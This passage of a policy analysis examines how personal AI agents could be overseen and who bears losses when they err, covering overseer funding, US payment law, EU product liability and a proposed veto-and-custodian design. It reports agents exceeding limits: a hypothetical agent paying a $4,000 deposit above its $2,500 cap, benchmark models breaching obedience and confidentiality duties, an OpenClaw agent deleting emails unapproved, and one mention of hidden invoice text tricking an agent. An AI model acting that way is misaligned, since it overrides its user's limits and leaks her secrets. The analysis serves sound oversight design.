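Having the user pay the overseer is safer in one important way than having the provider pay, because Ruth wants to know about her agent's mistakes, whereas a factory wanted to hide its pollution. Research on credit ratings that Duflo and colleagues cite offers some support. It compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

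However, an overseer that depends on Ruth's subscription has a reason to please her. It might approve a purchase she badly wants, or send her unnecessary warnings so that she feels she is getting her money's worth. Ruth also can't easily tell a careful overseer from one that never opens the records. If she chooses by price, she may pay too little for anyone to do the work, as happened in Gujarat.

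The fact that Ruth pays the overseer is a bigger problem when a bank relies on the overseer to check Ruth. If she can replace an overseer who refuses a transfer, the bank should doubt that the overseer is independent, much as the court doubted trustees whom Pugachev could replace at will.

After Ruth loses capacity, her money might still pay the overseer, but a relative such as her nephew may control the account. If he can stop the payments, he can get rid of an overseer who asks about his spending. Japan reduces this risk by having a court choose the supervisor and set the fee.

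### If a bank or insurer pays

A bank that must refund fraudulent payments would want an overseer to stop them, and an insurer that covers an agent's mistakes would want fewer claims. Both would want the overseer to judge accurately, but mainly about losses they would bear. An overseer they paid would tend to block too many payments and neglect other harm, such as an overpriced holiday or an email that offends Ruth's sister.

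Suppose a $900 payment has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, and the bank must refund it if it is. Blocking the payment saves the bank $9 on average. If blocking a legitimate payment costs Ruth $25 in late fees, the block costs her nearly $25 on average, none of which the bank pays. An overseer acting for the bank would block the payment, while one acting for Ruth would probably let it through or call her first.

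The bank could reduce this bias by compensating customers for payments that its overseer wrongly delays. It should also keep the overseer separate from its sales teams. Otherwise, the overseer might treat a transfer to a rival bank's savings account as suspicious, or pass on what it learns about Ruth's health to the insurance sales team.

### If a pooled fund pays

A pooled fund is the closest option to the Gujarat trial. Providers would pay a levy into the fund, and an independent body would assign overseers and pay them a fixed fee. Illinois offers a small precedent: its act requires large developers to share the cost of administering it, although they still pay their own auditors directly.

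If ten million people used personal agents and one in fifty needed a professional overseer at $100 a month, the fund would need $240 million a year, or $24 per user. Providers would probably pass this cost on to users, so people who never use an overseer would subsidise those who do.

A fund also moves some of the risk of capture to the body that runs it. Overseers would want to please that body because it assigns their work, and it might go easy on a large provider whose levy kept it running. A levy fixed by law would make the body less dependent on any one company's goodwill. A flat fee rewards overseers who hurry, which is one reason Gujarat combined it with re-checks.

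The fund's greatest advantage may be the information it could collect. Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because the regulator could punish them. The threat of punishment does not deter an agent, and one customer's complaint gives its provider little reason to change it. A fund that oversaw thousands of agents could publish each provider's rate of mistaken payments, which might affect the provider's sales.

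### Re-checking the overseer's work

Re-checks would be useful whoever pays the overseer. A second reviewer could compare a random sample of the overseer's approvals with bank records and the user's instructions. This is easier than re-checking pollution, which changes from day to day, because the record of a payment stays the same.

If an overseer wrongly approves ten payments in a year, a reviewer who examines a random 20% of its approvals has about an 89% chance of seeing at least one of the ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With only three bad approvals, the chance falls to about 49%. Re-checks would therefore work better for a firm with many customers, because a pattern in its errors would soon appear.

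The reviewer also needs to be independent. It should receive no business from the provider or the overseer, just as Gujarat's colleges could not win audit work from the factories. If the reviewer and the overseer are both AI models, they should also have different weaknesses.

If an overseer is paid for accuracy, its errors should include good payments it blocked as well as bad ones it approved. A bonus only for catching mistakes would reward an overseer that blocked almost everything. When a decision has no clear right answer, such as whether an email was tactful, the overseer might only learn to guess the reviewer's taste to earn a bonus.

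Random assignment would make little sense for Helen, whose value as an overseer comes from knowing Ruth. She takes no fee, so nobody can threaten to withhold one. A professional could still re-check a sample of her approvals once or twice a year, which would cost far less than hiring one to do the whole job.

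## Who is liable when the agent or its overseer fails

Even a careful overseer will sometimes miss a bad payment. Suppose Ruth needs a new boiler and tells her agent to get quotes and "sort it out". Her settings let it spend up to $2,500 on repairs without asking. The agent picks a heating firm and pays a $4,000 deposit, which the firm refuses to refund. Helen, who can pause the agent, received an alert the day before the payment but didn't open it.

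The loss might fall on Ruth, her bank or card company, the agent's provider, or Helen. Under current American law, Ruth would probably bear most of it.

### What the agent had authority to do

A human agent has authority to do what the principal tells him and whatever else he reasonably understands the task to require. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who may spend $100 on a courier but spends $150. If that exceeds his authority, he owes the principal the extra $50. By the same reasoning, a human assistant who ignored Ruth's limit would owe her $1,500.

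Software can't owe anyone anything, because it is not a legal person and has no assets. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) notes that the law treats software as an instrument of the person who uses it.

This also weakens Ruth's position against the heating firm. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) quotes a uniform act, adopted in most states, under which two automated systems can form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour what its chatbot had told a customer about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for itself. A court could use similar reasoning to hold Ruth to her agent's deal.

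Ruth's best argument is the $2,500 limit, but the firm could not see it. A seller can often enforce a deal that exceeded an agent's authority if the principal's own conduct made the agent appear authorised. If Ruth had set no limit, her instruction to "sort it out" might have covered the deposit, in which case even a human agent would have owed her nothing.

### When the bank has to refund

If the agent paid from Ruth's bank account, Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, limits what she can lose through unauthorised transfers. If somebody steals her debit card, she loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft (Benton, 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). If she reports it later, but within 60 days of the bank sending the relevant statement, the limit is $500. If no card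 or code was lost or stolen, she owes nothing as long as she reports the transfer within those 60 days. Her carelessness does not raise these limits.

The protection covers only "unauthorised" transfers. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines these as transfers that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an "access device", unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Access devices include debit cards and PINs, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*. Official guidance from the CFPB (2016) applies the exclusion even when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave.

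If Ruth entered her debit card or bank login so that the agent could use it, her bank can argue that this guidance covers the agent too. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* reads the rule this way. Ruth might reply that a program is not a "person", but then she either gave her login to the provider, which is a legal person, or made the payment herself using software, and the payment would be authorised in both cases. She has a better argument if the agent never sees her real login, as with Muse, because she may not have furnished an access device to the agent. The bank could answer that she furnished one to the provider.

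The bankers' association treats the question as unsettled. Its paper also misstates the rule on benefits by suggesting that a consumer who benefited from the transfer keeps her protection. Under the definition, a benefit counts against the consumer, so Ruth's claim would be weaker if the firm installed the boiler.

Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that AI agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. That could happen if courts decided that users had not furnished their access devices, because the bank must prove that a transfer was authorised and usually can't see an agent's settings. But if courts follow the CFPB's guidance on relatives, the bank needs to prove only that Ruth handed over her login. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, wrote in November 2026 that regulators had not yet applied the authority test to AI agents.

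The bankers' association notes that the exclusion does not apply to someone who obtained the card or login through fraud or robbery. If hidden text in an invoice tricked the agent into revealing Ruth's login and a thief then used it, she would have a good argument for a refund. If the text instead tricked the agent into sending the $4,000 to a thief who never had the login, the bank could treat the payment like any other the agent made.

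Notice to the bank is therefore an important part of the removal power. If Ruth disconnects the agent only in its app, and a fault lets it make another payment, the bank may still treat that payment as authorised. The bank should not do so once she has told it that the agent may no longer make payments. Benton explains that someone else can report an unauthorised transfer for the consumer, though the bank may ask for documents showing that the person acts for her. It is less certain that Helen could end the agent's authority by notifying the bank for Ruth, so Ruth should sign a letter in advance allowing Helen to do this.

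Banks must also extend the reporting deadlines for "extenuating circumstances", and the official examples include a hospital stay. Ruth would not lose her rights just because she was too ill to read a statement.

### Credit cards and Stripe Link

A credit card would give Ruth more ways to contest the payment. Regulation Z, the federal credit card rule, limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. But use counts as authorised if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which might cover an agent that overspent. According to Mondaq, the cardholder can also dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This would help Ruth if the firm never installed the boiler, but much less if the engineers were ready to start on Monday.

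The major card networks add their own promise that cardholders won't be liable for unauthorised transactions, and they let cardholders dispute some others, though a bank may still say that Ruth authorised her agent. The bankers' association worries that agents looking for lower fees will pay through newer systems, such as stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency), which may offer no such protection. An overseer with an amendment power could prevent this by restricting the agent to one credit card.

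Meta advertises Muse as the first AI agent covered by the purchase protections of Link, Stripe's payment service. The protections cover damaged or lost items, price drops, free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. Meta doesn't mention cover for a payment the user did not want. The return guarantee might solve the problem if Muse bought the wrong coat, but Ruth's $4,000 was a deposit for work, so she has nothing to send back.

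Users may not know which protection they have until they need it. Kelvin Chen, the bankers' association's head of policy, said in American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming* that people might lose all their money and not know how to get relief.

### What the provider has promised

Ruth could also claim against the agent's provider, because its product ignored a limit she had set. The terms of service would probably be the main obstacle. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April. All four placed much of the risk on users through warnings, disclaimers and limits on liability, and none accepted a duty of loyalty or care. Paying for a better plan generally did not change this. These terms covered general assistants, so a company selling a specialised agent could offer better ones.

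Greenwood shows that software companies accept such duties when customers insist. In the United States, a lawyer who shares a client's secrets with an outsider can lose the right to keep them out of court, but the lawyer's own agent does not count as an outsider. Many companies that sell software to law firms therefore agree to act as the firm's confidential agent for limited purposes. An agent provider could similarly promise to obey spending limits and refund any payment that breaks them.

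Without such a promise, Ruth could sue for negligence or under product liability law. Participants at the bankers' association's autumn 2025 symposium doubted that many consumers would bring such small claims. Lawyers are expensive, and arbitration clauses usually stop customers from suing together. American courts also often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in product liability cases.

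### Who would owe a duty of loyalty

Several proposals would give users stronger rights by imposing a duty of loyalty, generally on companies rather than on the software. Most include little detail on how to enforce that duty.

*Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford, has the most detailed plan. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose the duty on the companies that develop and deploy an agent, within the scope of what the user has delegated. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties that might influence the agent, and they could not steer users towards their partners against the users' interests. They could use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's approval before some high-stakes actions. That requirement could have stopped Ruth's $4,000 deposit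 if the law counted it as high-stakes.

Users often can't see that an agent has steered them, and each person's loss may be small, so the brief doesn't rely on lawsuits alone. It would require companies to report unauthorised actions and financial damage to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It also proposes that agents carry credentials showing whom they act for, who controls them and what they may do. At present, a bank treats an agent using Ruth's login as Ruth herself. With such credentials, her bank could see the $2,500 limit and refuse the payment. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August, would set up an FTC register of providers and develop similar credentials.

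Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* places responsibility on the organisation that runs the agent, and says consumers should be able to trust that organisation. It proposes guarantees about governance, data, instructions, communication between agents, and payments, but no penalty for breaking them. *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*, also from Consumer Reports, relies on market pressure and a public pledge by companies. Greenwood's *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* reports that a Consumer Reports vice-president has also called for standard tests of companies' claims. Tests and pledges could help Ruth choose an agent, but she can't count on a pledge to get her deposit back unless it is also in her contract. Greenwood notes that Consumer Reports' own user agreement denies any fiduciary relationship with its users.

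Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the duties bind whoever controls the relevant part of the system. If one company trains the agent and another decides when to update it, each is responsible for its own decisions. Lange's reason is that developers invite users to rely on them over months while keeping the power to change the product. A developer would breach its duty of loyalty if it put its own profit ahead of users' interests when making decisions about the agent, even if nobody lost money. To enforce the duties, Lange proposes measures such as advance notice of important changes and outside reviews by people with no commercial tie to the developer. The paper expressly does not deal with individual legal remedies, so it offers Ruth no way to recover her $4,000.

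Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes that companies that design and deploy conversational agents should have duties like those of doctors and lawyers. The companies would have to disclose conflicts of interest and protect private information. Erickson notes that human fiduciaries can face large financial penalties for breaching their duties, but does not set out a comparable scheme for AI companies.

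*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a procedure for organisations that already owe fiduciary duties, such as investment advisers, to build and audit AI that complies with those duties. If Ruth's investment adviser ran her agent, she might therefore already have a claim that Muse's users lack.

But loyalty may not be the right duty for Ruth's case. If the agent chose the heating firm because the firm pays the provider a commission, the provider has been disloyal. If the agent ignored the limit, a duty to obey instructions or to take reasonable care fits better. Erickson accepts that a fiduciary can make honest mistakes. A law that covered only conflicts of interest would leave users to bear the losses from many bad payments.

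### Duties that an overseer can check in a log

Any claim over the deposit would require proof of what Ruth had allowed. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) shows how to turn duties from agency law into events that a program can find in an agent's log. Its test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has AI agents negotiate refunds, bills and sales for a simulated user. The test covers the duties of loyalty, obedience, confidentiality, candour and diligence.

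The user sets two limits for each negotiation. The agent may accept an offer within the first limit by itself, must ask about one between the two, and must refuse anything beyond the second. Ruth could let her agent pay deposits up to $2,500, require it to ask about anything above that up to $5,000, and forbid anything higher. Paying a $4,000 deposit without her approval would then breach the duty of obedience, even if the price was fair.

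An overseer's software could adapt several of Liu's checks:

- The agent agreed to terms worse than the user's current limit.
- The agreement met an old limit, but the user had since tightened it.
- The agent accepted an offer that required approval, and no earlier approval covered it.
- A message told the other side the user's limit or a protected private fact.
- The agent asked the user to approve an amount that the other side had not offered.

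Liu ran 17 models through 1,435 negotiations each. In 48% of the 13,755 agreements they reached, the agent breached at least one duty of loyalty, obedience or confidentiality. The best model reached the right outcome without such a breach in 75% of negotiations, compared with 92% for a simple program that followed careful rules. With 16 of the 17 models, the agent revealed the user's limit more often than it broke it. A seller who knows that Ruth will pay $5,000 has little reason to ask for less.

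Liu tested only open-weight models, with their longer reasoning turned off or reduced, in invented negotiations against an opponent that exploited every disclosed limit. The results therefore do not show how often Muse or Dots breach such duties. But the checks could work with any agent that keeps a complete log.

Logs would also help allocate blame. If the log shows that Ruth approved only a $2,400 deposit, the provider can't claim that she agreed to $4,000. If it shows that Helen approved $4,000, Ruth may have a claim against Helen. In the McLean case, the claim against the protector failed for lack of proof.

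Preventing the breach is better still. With one model, Liu added ordinary code that blocked binding steps the agent had no authority to take. The code prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it did not stop the agent from disclosing secrets because it did not read the agent's messages.

### The EU's new product liability rules

If Ruth lived in the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) might seem to help her. It makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless, and covers products that reach the EU market from 9 December 2026.

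The directive expressly treats software as a product, including cloud software. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. This rule suits personal agents, whose behaviour can change overnight. OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide a week before the directive's start date, but an update that substantially changed the product could still bring it under the directive. Muse has so far launched only in the United States and Britain, where the directive doesn't apply.

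The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and, in some circumstances, presume that the product was defective. The company can't escape this liability through its terms of service.

However, the directive compensates victims only for death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes. According to its preamble, neither purely financial loss nor a breach of privacy is enough by itself.

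A €4,000 deposit paid by mistake would therefore almost certainly not qualify. Ruth has lost the money, but nothing she owns is damaged. She might argue that her bank balance is corrupted data, but the balance correctly records the payment. The result would be the same if she sued the maker of an AI overseer that failed to catch the payment. The directive would not cover Helen at all, because she provides a service rather than a product.

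If the agent cancelled Ruth's heating contract in January and her pipes burst, she could also claim for the damage to her house. Lost emails might be grounds for a claim too. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that in February an AI security researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval, but it deleted emails from her inbox. However, the directive may not cover OpenClaw, because it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

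A European user who loses money to a bad payment would have to rely on national contract or negligence law, or on payment rules. The directive does not take away the user's rights under those laws.

### How careful an overseer should have to be

Finally, Ruth might recover the money from Helen. A written agreement could make Helen liable for failing to take ordinary care, meaning the care a reasonably careful person in her position would take. It could instead make her liable only for gross negligence, or only for wilful misconduct. Gross negligence is a serious failure, such as ignoring an obvious danger, though the definition varies among American states. Wilful misconduct means doing something she knows to be wrong.

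The table shows how each standard might apply. In each case, Helen had the power to stop the payment.

| What Helen does | Liable for lack of ordinary care | Liable only for gross negligence | Liable only for wilful misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a convincing forged invoice after checking it properly | Probably not | No | No |
| Misses one alert while travelling | Probably | No | No |
| Ignores every alert for three months | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
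| Approves a payment to her son that she knows Ruth doesn't owe | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Holding Helen to a standard of ordinary care gives her the strongest reason to open alerts, but it might stop her from taking the job, because she would be unpaid and could owe $4,000 after one distracted afternoon. Even if Ruth never sued her, an heir could sue after Ruth's death. A provider facing a claim from Ruth could also argue that Helen caused part of the loss.

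If Helen is liable only for wilful misconduct, she will find it easier to accept the role, but she can also ignore her alerts for months with little risk of liability. Ruth might then be worse off than if she had no overseer, because she would probably check the agent more often if she knew that nobody else did.

Gross negligence is the better standard for an unpaid friend, who would then be liable for three months of neglect but not for a missed alert. This recommendation rests on a judgement about likely behaviour, because no study seems to have measured how any of these standards affects overseers' willingness to serve or their diligence.

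A short list of tasks in the agreement, such as opening alerts about new payees, would make it easier to tell a slip from serious neglect. The agreement could also name someone to cover Helen's holidays.

Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which many American states have adopted, a power of attorney can't excuse the person who holds it from liability for acting dishonestly, with an improper motive or with reckless indifference to the principal's interests. Ruth could write the same limit into Helen's agreement.

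Even if Helen is liable, she may owe less than $4,000. If Ruth would have paid a $2,500 deposit to have the same boiler fitted, her loss may be closer to $1,500. If she didn't want the boiler at all, her loss is the full $4,000.

### Volunteers, professionals and insurers

The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 similarly protects unpaid volunteers for charities and public bodies, generally shielding them from liability for ordinary negligence but not gross negligence. It would not cover Helen if she were helping privately as a friend. It might if she served through a charity that ran an overseer scheme, though Ruth could still have a claim against the charity.

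A professional should be liable for failing to take ordinary care, since Ruth pays for skill and can't easily judge it. A firm can also spread its losses across its clients, while Helen has nobody to share them with. Suppose a firm has 1,000 clients and each year carelessly misses a $4,000 payment for five of them. Refunding all five costs $20,000, which the firm can cover by adding $20 to each client's annual fee.

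The firm might still cap its liability. A cap of one month's fee would give it little reason to be careful. Setting the cap at the amount the agent can spend in a month would cover most of what Ruth could lose before the next review. If the overseer is an AI product, Ruth should read its terms as closely as the agent's. An overseer whose terms disclaim responsibility for missed payments may still be useful, but she would bear the loss when it fails.

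Insurance may not cover these mistakes. American home insurance typically covers liability only for injuries and damaged property, so it probably wouldn't help Helen repay a lost deposit. A professional would need professional liability insurance, which covers financial harm to clients.

Some insurers want to exclude AI from such policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including professional liability, that applies to claims arising from anyone's use of AI. Under that wording, a firm that supervises AI agents could be uninsured for most of its work, because nearly every claim against it would arise from a client's agent.

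A professional overseer should therefore show Ruth, when she signs and at each renewal, that its insurance expressly covers mistakes in supervising AI. Specialist AI insurance exists, but mostly for businesses.

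## What the cases share and how an overseer could be set up

Eight existing arrangements make a person or a program responsible for checking, or at least hearing about, someone else's affairs.

| Overseer | Who appoints | Who pays | What the overseer sees | Powers | Duty | Who can remove the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust protector under the American uniform act | Settlor | The trust | Information related to the protector's powers | Any the trust document grants, such as removal, veto and amendment | A trustee's duty, except for a power to remove trustees | A court, or anyone the document names |
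| Japan's supervisor | Family court | Principal | Guardian's reports, principal's finances | Acts in emergencies; asks the court to dismiss the guardian | Duty of care; regular reports to the court | Family court |
| Germany's supervising guardian | Court, after signs of trouble | Principal, or public funds | The attorney's accounts | Claims money back; revokes the power with the court's approval | To enforce the principal's rights | Court |
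| New York's monitor | Principal | Usually nobody | Records from the attorney and third parties | Asks a court to remove the attorney | None set out in the statute | Principal, while capable |
| Broker's trusted contact | Customer | Nobody | What the firm discloses | None | None under FINRA's rules | Customer |
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | User | Nobody | A short alert | None | None, though OpenAI encourages a check-in | User |
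| Meta's Sentinel | Meta | Meta | Everything Muse sends to the internet | Veto | None of its own, as software | Meta |
| Auditor in the Gujarat trial | Researchers, by lottery | Central fund | The factory's emissions | None; reports to the regulator | Accurate reporting | Regulator, but not the factory |

In most of these arrangements, the party being overseen neither chooses nor pays the overseer. The Sentinel is the exception, because Meta builds and runs the program that checks Meta's own agent.

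Overseers who are close to the protected person, such as trusted contacts, tend to have little power. Trust protectors are an exception. Ruth could give a friend all three powers, and the McLean, Pugachev and Wyly disputes all involved protectors with close ties to a trustee or settlor.

Removing an attorney usually requires a court. In Japan, Germany and New York, the overseer investigates and a judge decides whether to end the attorney's authority. An AI agent's overseer could reasonably pause the agent without going to court, since a pause is easy to reverse.

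Of the eight, only the Sentinel checks every outgoing action before it takes effect. The human overseers mostly learn of a mistake afterwards, except for a protector who can veto a few large decisions.

This design for Ruth's household is original and untested. It draws on the eight arrangements and on recent research into access control. Its figures are invented unless they come from a named source.

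### Third-person controls already on the market

No major personal agent seems to let an adult user give another person the right to approve or suspend its actions. Meta describes no such role for Muse. Users of OpenAI's Dots can set Custom Rules for what a dot may do alone, what it must ask about and what it may never do, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. OpenAI's software also reviews actions that could affect the user's accounts or share her information. Nothing published about Instinct or Grok Bot seems to mention a role for another person.

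The closest match is OpenClaw, an open-source agent. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced* explains that the owner can name approvers on the messaging services Discord and Telegram. Only they can approve or deny requests there, and they don't have to include the person who gave the agent the task. Ruth could make her daughter Anna the approver. But the approvals cover computer commands and plug-ins, so Anna might have to judge a line of code instead of a message like "pay the roofer $900". Anna could also choose "allow always", which would widen the agent's permissions when Ruth had only asked her to check a request.

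OpenAI lets a parent with a linked account stop a teenager's ChatGPT Work, the company's productivity agent, from using public websites, according to Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*. The link ends when OpenAI determines that the child has become an adult.

Workplace products go further. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes how administrators decide who may use a connected app and when ChatGPT must ask before using it. Workato's *Business approvals* lets a company name an approver who reviews an agent's action in advance, for example before the agent gives an employee access to an application. The technology for an overseer therefore exists, but providers have not offered it to adults for their private affairs.

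### One household's month

Suppose Ruth's agent takes 400 actions a month. She has told it to get a second opinion on any payment above $200, any new payee and any message that contains her address. If 5% of its actions meet one of these conditions, the overseer has 20 to review each month. At three minutes each, that takes an hour.

To compare overseers, suppose also that four of the 400 actions are mistakes, two above Ruth's limits and two below them. Assume, optimistically, that a human overseer recognises every mistake she reads. An AI overseer catches half the mistakes, because it shares some of the agent's weaknesses, and wrongly questions 2% of good actions.

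| Overseer | Actions reviewed | Human time a month | Mistakes caught | Good actions questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | 20 | 1 hour | 2 of 4 | 18 |
| Paid professional | 20, with five calls to Ruth | 1 hour 50 minutes | 2 of 4 | 18 |
| Second AI system | 400 | None | 2 of 4 | 8 |
| AI that shortens a human's list | 400 by the AI, 10 by the human | 30 minutes | 2 of 4 | 8 |
| AI that adds to a human's list | 400 by the AI, 29 by the human | 1 hour 27 minutes | 3 of 4 | 26 |

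Anna would do the reviews for free and would recognise most of the names. But the reviews would interrupt her about twenty times, and she could not fairly judge a payment to herself.

A professional has no stake in Ruth's money but knows less about her life. If he has to call her about five of the requests, for ten minutes each, his work takes nearly twice as long as Anna's. At $60 an hour, he would charge Ruth $110 a month.

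With the second AI system, nobody has to spend time reading the record, but the system stops eight good actions a month. Ruth would have to sort those out herself, and nobody would do it if she became too ill.

Using an AI to screen actions for a human overseer can help or do harm, depending on whether the AI can remove actions from the human's list or only add to it. If it passes on only the actions it finds suspicious, Anna saves half an hour but may never see one of the two large mistakes she would have caught. If she reads everything above the limits as well as whatever the AI flags below them, she spends 27 minutes more than she would without the AI and catches one more mistake. If a mistake costs Ruth $60 on average, the extra reading would be worthwhile even if a professional charged $27 for it.

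This result depends on the AI raising few false alarms. If it wrongly questioned 10% of good actions, Anna would have 59 actions to read, which would take almost three hours, and she would probably start approving them unread.

Ruth should therefore choose Anna, with an AI that can add to her list but not shorten it. The AI should come from a company other than the agent's provider and check payments against bank records. Any request that would benefit Anna should go to Ruth's friend Helen. A user without a suitable relative or friend could pay a professional to do Anna's part.

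Ruth should decide separately what the agent may use and what Anna may see. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), older participants were generally more comfortable with an assistant using their information than with sharing it with clinicians or carers. The study recommends separate permissions that users can revise. For example, a person could let the assistant use her sleep data but keep it out of the summaries her carer receives. Ruth's agent could likewise book an appointment at a cancer clinic and show Anna only the taxi fare.

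### Removal that takes effect everywhere

If Ruth gives the agent her own passwords, Anna may have to change them all to stop it, which could also lock Ruth out. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an alternative in which a separate program, called a custodian, holds the credentials. The agent asks for an action, and the custodian checks it against what the user has approved before carrying it out. If the custodian also accepted a stop order from Anna, she could cut the agent off from every account it reached through the custodian, and Ruth's own logins would still work.

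Some businesses already give agents separate access. Walmart gives Muse its own profile with a spending limit that the shopper sets, according to KBY Technologies' *Walmart Meta Muse AI Shopping*. Observer's *Banking’s Next Interface Isn’t an App. It’s an A.I. Agent* (2026) describes an account at the brokerage Robinhood in which an agent can read the customer's whole portfolio but trade only with money she has set aside. Arrangements like these should make it possible to shut out an agent without closing the customer's own account.

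American banks are more restrictive. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said in October that they would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. Wells Fargo allows them at the customer's own risk, and its new terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised. Chase's terms will do much the same from January 2027. Ruth may therefore struggle to get a refund from her bank, so she has more reason to give the agent a separate card with a low limit. JPMorgan and Citigroup still allow read-only access through approved services, which is all the overseer's software needs.

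Disconnecting the agent may not stop work it has already started. If the agent has arranged to buy a non-refundable ticket at midnight, Anna needs to cancel that order too. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that revocation should invalidate active credentials, stop pending actions and, where appropriate, trigger rules on deleting or keeping data.

The agent may also have passed part of a job to another program. *VERA* (2026) sets out rules for withdrawing one grant of authority without cancelling others that remain valid. Suppose Ruth and her agent have each separately allowed a travel program to read her calendar. If she dismisses the agent, the program can keep using the access she gave it directly. That is sensible when she changes provider, but in an emergency Anna would need a broader stop that also suspended the travel program until Ruth restored it.

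Ruth could set up automatic payments with her bank for rent, insurance and utilities, outside the agent's control. Anna could then pause everything the agent does, and those bills would still be paid.

The agent's record must remain available after the agent is dismissed because Ruth may need it to prove a loss. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that a user must delete a dot entirely to clear its retained context. Anna should therefore be able to save a copy of the record elsewhere before the agent is deleted. Each entry should include the date, the action, the amount, the recipient, the permission that allowed it and the name of anyone who approved it.

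*Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (Schneier, 2025) argues more broadly for keeping people's data separate from the AI systems that use it. Different models could then work with the same data, and the user could see who had read it. Schneier is developing such a system at the company Inrupt, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. The main advantage for Ruth is that a new agent could start with her instructions and list of payees. She should still check anything the old agent had inferred about her, or its mistakes would carry over.

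### A veto with a threshold, a deadline and a rule for silence

A threshold based only on price would miss many serious actions. *Delegation Rights* recommends extra confirmation for actions such as irreversible transfers, changes to security settings, legally binding forms, the deletion of important data, and medical or legal messages. Ruth also needs a limit on total spending, because an agent that may spend $200 at a time without asking could spend $1,000 in five payments. She might set a weekly limit of $500.

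Anna's approval should cover one exact action. One method in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* ties an approval to a standard description of the operation. If Anna approved a $450 payment to a plumber, the custodian would refuse to pay $540, or to send $450 to a different account.

OpenClaw's requests expire after 30 minutes by default, and the agent treats silence as a refusal. That may suit a programmer at her desk, but Anna could easily miss a request during a meeting. She could instead be given 24 hours to respond, after which the request would go to Helen for another 12. If neither replied, a payment to a new payee would lapse, but an established bill would go through if it was no more than 10% above the last one.

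The veto also has to cover every way the agent can pay. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment service, need the user's approval and a biometric check, according to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*. But a dot can also make approved purchases with cards the user has saved on shops' websites, and a veto that existed only in Wallet would miss those. Ruth should remove her saved cards from the shops and give the agent a card that declines any charge above the limit until Anna has approved it.

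If a product always requires the user's own approval, as Muse does for purchases, Anna's approval should be needed as a second check only for purchases above Ruth's limits.

### Amendments that can only narrow

The safest rule for Anna's amendment power is that every action allowed after her change must also have been allowed before it. In mathematical notation, if P is the set of actions the agent may take:

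P(after) ⊆ P(before)

Anna could lower the spending limit from $200 to $100 or remove a payee, but she could not add one. With Dots' Custom Rules, she could move an action from "allowed" to "ask first" or from "ask first" to "blocked", but not in the other direction.

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) applies a similar principle when one agent delegates to another. It notes that software needs an agreed ordering of permissions to tell which is narrower, and that this ordering differs between subjects. A lower price limit is clearly narrower. But if Anna changes "book a cheap hotel" to "book a hotel near the hospital", each instruction allows some bookings that the other forbids. The system should treat such changes as widening and refer them to Ruth.

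Narrower permissions must also apply to any program that works for the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent assigned to summarise material should not inherit the right to change it. If Anna blocks the agent from sending messages, it should not be able to ask another program to send them.

Narrowing can still benefit Anna, for example if she removes her brother from the list of payees. The system should therefore tell Ruth about each change, which should expire after 30 days unless she confirms it. If Ruth could no longer decide, Helen would decide in her place.

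Memory needs stricter treatment than permissions because a false memory, such as "Ruth always agrees to Anna's requests", could widen the agent's powers without changing any setting. Anna should be able to mark a memory as doubtful but not to write one. The agent would then stop relying on the marked memory until Ruth had reviewed it. Dots do not fully support this. Engadget reports that users can ask a dot not to use certain information but cannot delete individual memories.

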